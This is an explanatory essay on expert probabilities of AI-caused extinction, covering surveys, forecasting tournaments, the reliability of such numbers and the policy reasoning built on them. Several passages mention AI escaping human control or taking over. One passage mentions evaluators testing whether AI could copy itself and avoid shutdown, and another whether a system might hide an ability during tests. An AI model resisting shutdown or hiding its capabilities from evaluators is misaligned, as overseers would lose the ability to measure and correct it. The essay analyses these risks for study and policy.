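Most people first heard such probabilities from individuals. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That statement gives no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported.

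The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called a chance of at least 10% "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table also includes two older figures that Axios cited, from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

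| Person | Outcome | Deadline in the reports | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None | None stated | At least 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Hinton | Extinction | None | None stated | 10% to 20% |
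| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated | 25% |

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano also wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This implies that he considers permanent loss of control more likely than not under that condition, but he doesn't say how likely the deaths would be.

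These statements show that some people in the field worry about extinction, but they aren't a representative sample. People who had just read a colleague's warning chose whether to comment, and journalists chose whom to quote. A researcher who put the risk at 0.1% had little reason to post about it, and journalists had little reason to quote them.

### How much of the spread comes from the questions?

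Some of these figures are compatible even though they look far apart. A person could consistently give a 1% chance to extinction by AI, 4% to AI killing a tenth of humanity, and 15% to permanent disempowerment, and would then roughly agree with three studies.

Deadlines matter as much, because an estimate for the next decade doesn't tell us the risk over the rest of the century. If Hubinger's 10% is right for the decade to 2036 and the risk stays the same in every later decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 54%. But if he thinks most of the risk comes before 2036, his figure for 2100 might be only slightly above 10%.

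People can easily drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat the number. Williams's 70% is conditional on no regulation and no slowdown. If he gave that condition a 50% chance, his unconditional estimate would be 35% plus the risk from scenarios with regulation or a slowdown. The median expert on the LEAP panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, though one restricted release would fall well short of a coordinated slowdown.

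A less obvious condition is what the speaker assumes people will do. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes people who give a high P(doom) because they think the world mostly *can't* prevent a catastrophe from those who think it can but *won't*. Listeners who mistake the second group for the first may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster.

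But differences between the questions explain only part of the disagreement. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration forecast the same outcome by the same date, and their final forecasts differed by a factor of more than 160. The researchers in the 2023 survey also answered a single question, and their answers ranged from 0% to more than 70%.

### How much comes from who answers?

The audience at a public event at Harvard University is an extreme example of self-selection. Beforehand, they answered a question the organisers had adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to the kind of people who attend such events, along with changed wording, the use of ranges instead of exact answers, and the two years of AI progress in between.

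Surveys of researchers can have a milder form of the same problem, because most people don't reply. The response rate in the University College London survey was 7.6%. Suppose that one researcher in five is worried and gives 30%, while the rest give 2%. The true average is about 8%. If the worried researchers are three times as likely to reply as the rest, the survey's average will be 14%. If they are less likely to reply, perhaps because they are tired of the subject, the average will be too low, and nobody knows which way the bias runs.

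High estimates also come from outside AI safety circles. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and that they were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten. How alarming the second finding is depends on what they meant, since a single program running unsupervised on a stolen server and a government run by machines would both be outside human control.

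### Does knowing the arguments make people more worried?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether sceptical experts are simply unfamiliar with the case for concern. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at a leading conference, and 111 replied. Of those, 63% said they had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", and a third said the same about the alignment problem. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas.

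The experts tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The first group thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The second group expected self-preservation to emerge in advanced systems. Holding one of these beliefs doesn't require holding the others. For example, a system without goals of its own could still be hard to switch off if hospitals and power grids depended on it. That experts tended to hold them together anyway suggests that many start from a general view of AI and answer particular questions to match.

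Field infers that the place to start is explaining the basic concepts better. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, which could explain the correlation. The sample contained only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. These researchers were somewhat less familiar than the others with the practical side of machine learning, so a sceptic could equally claim that knowing how the systems work makes people calmer. Even the less worried experts didn't dismiss the subject, and 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

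The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on whether people give low probabilities because they don't know the arguments for concern. Its sceptics spent eight weeks reading those arguments and discussing them with people who believed them, and their estimates hardly changed. Unfamiliarity may explain some AI researchers' low figures, but it can't explain those of the sceptics in this study.

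### What the two sides disagree about

The participants in the adversarial collaboration agreed about more than their forecasts suggest. Both groups put the chance that AI will surpass nearly all humans by 2100 at roughly 90%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. The sceptics mostly thought that the worst would take much longer to arrive, and that people would have time to respond.

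Differences in values seem to play little part in disagreements about existential risk from AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Guests on opposite sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Arguments about whether people should have AI companions depended much more on what the speakers valued.

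One of their comparisons is between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what current systems can do. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, such as personal AI assistants that block other AI systems' attempts to manipulate you, much as a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy replies in effect that this works only if people can recover from failures, and that keeping a superintelligence safe would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century. They disagree mainly about how fast capabilities will grow and whether mistakes will be reversible. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with many of their critics about the same two questions.

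Evidence can in principle settle disagreements about forecasts and causes. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an evaluation group such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by about one percentage point.

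## Can such probabilities be trusted, and what follows if they cannot?

Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, but he has little faith in the figure. He told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is making a "wild guess" from "gut feeling" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). He also told the BBC that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (reported in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

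If he is right, governments can't simply base a policy on a number from a survey. But they still have to judge the risk, because doing nothing is also a policy, and it makes sense only if the risk is small enough.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argue in detail against using these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by counting similar cases, calculating from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that none of these works for existential risk from AI.

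Car insurers estimate a driver's risk by looking at how often similar drivers crash. Grouping drivers differently might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events have fewer close parallels, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, thinks one can usually find some. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but countries had withdrawn from other international agreements, which gave some idea of how likely Greece was to leave. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths as parallels. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us judge whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

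A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. Astronomers know how the size of asteroid impacts relates to their frequency, so they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones to a catastrophic one that nobody has observed. We have no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is far less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

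Forecasters are left with judgement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the resulting figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the explanations that forecasters wrote in the 2022 persuasion tournament and found speculation instead of quantitative models. In one scenario, AI cooled the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wiped out humanity. The estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

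### Can forecasters earn our trust?

We often trust people's judgement because they have been right before, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual ways of scoring forecasts hardly register mistakes about rare events. To illustrate this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second forecaster therefore gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high.

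Suppose these forecasters answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would have to answer around a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a related point that Tetlock and the risk analyst Nassim Taleb made in 2013, that nobody had worked out how to design a tournament that tests probabilities below 1%.

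Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". Nearly all of those hundred million questions are useless for detecting it, because the two forecasters would treat them the same way. If both answered the *same* questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If the questions were only about very rare events, a few hundred might be enough. For example, if a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the figures were probably too high. It is harder to find 300 rare events that resemble an AI takeover closely enough for the results to be relevant.

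They also suspect that most errors are overestimates. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The group described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* fits this suspicion, since three-quarters of its members gave more than a 10% chance that highly advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. But selection can't have strongly affected everyone, since the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave only 0.38%.

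### How much depends on the wording?

The survey of AI researchers that produced a median of 5% has drawn criticism for its questions and its choice of respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that the organisers had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences.

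AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers some of these criticisms. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. The organisers also used three versions of the extinction question. One specified no cause or period, one named loss of control as the cause, and one covered only the next 100 years. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. It was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These results are strong evidence against the charge that a worried minority produced the result, but they answer Dietterich less well, because all three versions prompted respondents to think about extinction.

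An experiment on wording by the organisers of the 2022 tournament is harder to dismiss. They showed some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found such a large effect, and that a person who meant 0.0001% but preferred whole numbers would write 0 or 1, not 5.

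Even if that is right, we don't know which wording gets closer to the truth. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledges in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). AI Impacts says its respondents' predictions are often inconsistent and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

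### The accuracy check of 2025

Nobody can yet grade a forecast about 2100, but the tournament also asked about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, compared them with the forecasts. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the progress AI actually made:

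| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

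Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and there the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did worse than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

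The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, so Shendruk is wrong to suggest that combining guesses never makes them more reliable. But combining forecasts helped on questions where people had relevant evidence and their errors partly cancelled out. If everyone makes the same mistake about AI takeover, the median will be wrong too.

Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so neither the more worried forecasters nor the less worried ones can claim a better record. The 38 questions were unlikely to settle the matter, since *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds that even 100 are too few to reveal differences in forecasters' long-run accuracy. The four AI results also depended on the same wave of progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

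The superforecasters underestimated AI, but this gives only limited reason to think their low estimates for 2100 are too low. If advanced AI arrives earlier, there are more years in which things could go wrong. But the sceptics in the institute's 2023 study already gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. If they became certain of this and changed nothing else, their 0.12% estimate would rise only to about 0.13%. Their estimate is low mainly because of what they expect such AI, and people, to do, and none of the results in the table tests those expectations.

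More of these forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists.

### Why low estimates are no safer

Everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about a 10% estimate also applies to an estimate of 0.01%. Someone who gives the lower figure has no past cases to count, no theory to calculate from and no record of success on similar questions. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty applies in both directions. It does, because nobody can say that a policy raises a risk without some idea of the risk with and without it.

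In one respect, very low estimates are the more fragile. Suppose a careful argument puts the chance of takeover at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 5%. Then:

P(takeover) = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

That is 0.05%, about 500 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A 10% estimate is much less sensitive. If there is a 1% chance that the argument for it is worthless and the true risk is zero, the estimate falls only to 9.9%. Narayanan and Kapoor quote with approval Bostrom's general point that when a probability is low, the chance that our assessment is wrong often matters more than the assessment itself. The 5% in this example is also a guess. The calculation shows that confidence in a tiny number requires great confidence in the reasoning behind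 it, not that the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor scrutinise high estimates more closely because they think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that anyone who wants to restrict AI development therefore has to justify their numbers. This principle is reasonable, but it concerns who has to justify their position and isn't evidence that the risk is low. People who want restrictions can also appeal to freedom, because AI companies may be exposing everyone else to a danger they never agreed to. Governments usually put the burden of proof on the builder of a nuclear power station, who has to show that it is safe.

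### Alternatives to a single number

When evidence is weak, a person can give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, meaning that a set of probabilities represents the person's beliefs. In a 2025 interview that Fortune reported, Hinton said that the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. Hardly anyone could object to that range, but it is too wide to help with most decisions, and a narrower, more useful range would be harder to defend.

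An imprecise probability, given as a range, is different from an average with uncertainty around it. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the world is robust, with a 0.1% risk of takeover, and a 10% chance that it is fragile, with a 20% risk. Your overall probability is 2.09% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%), even though you probably live in a world where the risk is only 0.1%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues for presenting the whole spread of possibilities because averages mislead when the inputs are this uncertain. But if you accept the weights, the average is still the number that matters for a decision you must make today. The spread shows how much you could gain by finding out which kind of world you live in. Someone with an imprecise probability doesn't accept any particular weights, so has no average to use.

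Scenarios avoid numbers. Harford retells a story from the planning expert Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even if their figures were accurate, they had missed the important question of whether that power would go into mainframes or into laptops and games consoles. A P(doom) of 5% is similarly unhelpful to someone deciding what to do. Making sure that people can shut down data centres may help against a sudden takeover, but it would do little against the gradual replacement of workers, soldiers and officials. Scenarios can show which measures would help in several futures, but not which future is likely.

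A conditional forecast connects a probability to something people can observe. For example, the 2023 study asked whether evaluators will find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at about 0.1%, but Karger reports that they would raise this to 1% if evaluators did find it. They gave that finding only about a 1% chance by 2030. To be consistent, they should put the risk at about 0.09% if it doesn't happen, so they didn't expect the answer to change their estimate much. Even so, other people now know what evidence would make the sceptics more worried.

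Governments could use such forecasts to agree on a response before they agree on the risk. They might pass a law now that restricts the most capable systems only if an evaluator reports a particular ability. Sceptics and worried people could both vote for it, since sceptics would expect the restrictions never to take effect. The law would fail if the evaluator's report came too late or if a system hid the ability during tests.

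Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of that last disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People will be able to count the smaller harms as they occur, much as astronomers count small asteroids. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because large and small asteroids obey the same physics, while a costly software error and an attempt to seize power may have different causes.

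### How probable must a disaster be?

Whether any of these methods is good enough depends on the decision. The standard approach is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses this reasoning to explain why he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, though he admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he doesn't know how worried to be.

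His calculation uses the amount by which an action *reduces* the risk, which P(doom) alone doesn't give. A 20% risk that nobody can change is no reason to spend money on prevention, but a 1% risk is a very good reason if a cheap safeguard would halve it.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and that a government values each life at $1 million, for a total loss of $8,000 trillion. The government is considering two measures. A programme of safety tests and better security at AI companies would cost $10 billion and remove 1% of the risk. A long worldwide halt to advanced AI would cost $100 trillion in lost growth, a little less than the world produces in a year, and remove half of the risk.

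| | Modest programme | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $100 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 50% |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 0.1% | $80 billion | $4 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 10% | $8 trillion | $400 trillion |
| Worth its cost if the risk is above | 0.0125% | 2.5% |

The modest programme is worthwhile unless the risk is below one in 8,000, so people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% can both support it. The halt is clearly worthwhile at 10% and clearly not at 0.1%. The threshold is 2.5%, and experts' median estimates fall on both sides of it. The unreliability of the estimates therefore matters a great deal for the halt and hardly at all for the programme.

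These thresholds depend on the assumptions. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million, and at $10 million the halt is worthwhile if P(doom) is above 0.25%. If the halt removed only a twentieth of the risk instead of half, the threshold would be ten times higher. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, no probability would justify the halt. So two people who give the same P(doom) can disagree about a halt because they disagree about what it would achieve.

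None of these cases requires the government to believe that a catastrophe is more likely than not. The cheap measure is justified if the risk isn't negligible. To justify the expensive one, somebody has to defend a probability of at least a few per cent, or a fraction of one per cent if lives are valued more highly.

### Precaution

Suppose the government thinks the evidence supports only a range from 0.1% to 10%. Expected value then favours the modest programme throughout the range but doesn't settle whether to halt. A precautionary rule can settle it by judging each option by its worst expected loss within the range. At 10%, the expected loss is $800 trillion if the government does nothing and $500 trillion with a halt, including the cost of the halt, so the rule favours the halt. Taleb and colleagues, whom *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* also quotes, argue that an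 existential risk needs to be "killed in the egg" while doing so is still cheap.

Precaution is most convincing when early action requires little sacrifice and waiting could be fatal. Precautions that require large sacrifices can also have bad outcomes. A halt might delay cures for diseases, or leave the research to secretive developers who take less care. If a government considers only the worst result of one choice, whether building AI or stopping, it will always favour the other. To treat both fairly, it has to estimate how likely each result is, even though precaution was supposed to avoid the need for such estimates.

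Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Better security at AI companies might qualify, since it also keeps out ordinary criminals. But a $10 billion programme whose only benefit was to reduce existential risk would fail this test, even though it is worth eight times its cost if the risk is 0.1%. Englander suggests also checking that the policies are helpful on balance if the risk is high.

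### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value reasoning has a well-known problem with tiny probabilities. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky invented and Bostrom developed, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You think the chance of this is only one in a quadrillion. But the stranger can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value, and almost everyone thinks you should still keep the wallet. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

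Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in arguments about AI. Some people count all the humans who might ever live among the victims of extinction, which makes the loss so vast that preventing it seems more important than anything else, however unlikely extinction is. In the example above, if extinction also prevented a million times as many future lives as there are people today, and those lives counted equally, the halt would be worthwhile at any risk above one in 40 million. Nobody can tell whether the risk from AI is above such a figure, so the case for a halt would rest entirely on the size of the stakes.

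But a 0.1% risk to everyone alive is very different from the mugger's promise. People reasonably insure their homes against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The mugger can also increase the reward at will, whereas the number of people alive is fixed. The objection therefore works against costly measures that make sense only because of minute probabilities and astronomical numbers of future people, but not against measures that would be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today.

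It's also a mistake to treat the risk as minute just because one person has little chance of preventing it. A researcher might have only one chance in a hundred million of preventing extinction and still save 80 lives in expectation. Many ordinary precautions are similar. Airlines are sensible to employ safety inspectors, even though each one has little chance of preventing a particular crash.

### Attention to the worst outcome

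Taking an unlikely catastrophe seriously uses up attention as well as money. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculations of its probability or timing were very common. They argue that such numbers have an "aura" of objectivity, which gives authors the standing of experts and makes action seem necessary. Almost none of the papers discussed what advanced AI would require, such as chips, investment and political support. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to focus less on the worst conceivable consequences and more on how AI fits into society now, because politicians and the public have limited attention.

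They are right that the social and material conditions deserve study, and not only because of present harms. The likelihood of a takeover also depends on who owns the data centres, what companies gain by cutting corners and how much control people hand over. Researchers can observe these things today, which makes them better evidence than more guesses about 2100. Some recent work already takes this approach, including Kulveit and colleagues' account of how economies and states might stop needing people, which was published after Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024.

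The case for ignoring the worst outcome is weaker. As Bareis and colleagues themselves explain, analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. Considering only the size exaggerates the danger from AI, but leaving out the largest loss because its probability is uncertain in effect sets that probability to zero, an estimate that can seem as objective and scientific as any other.
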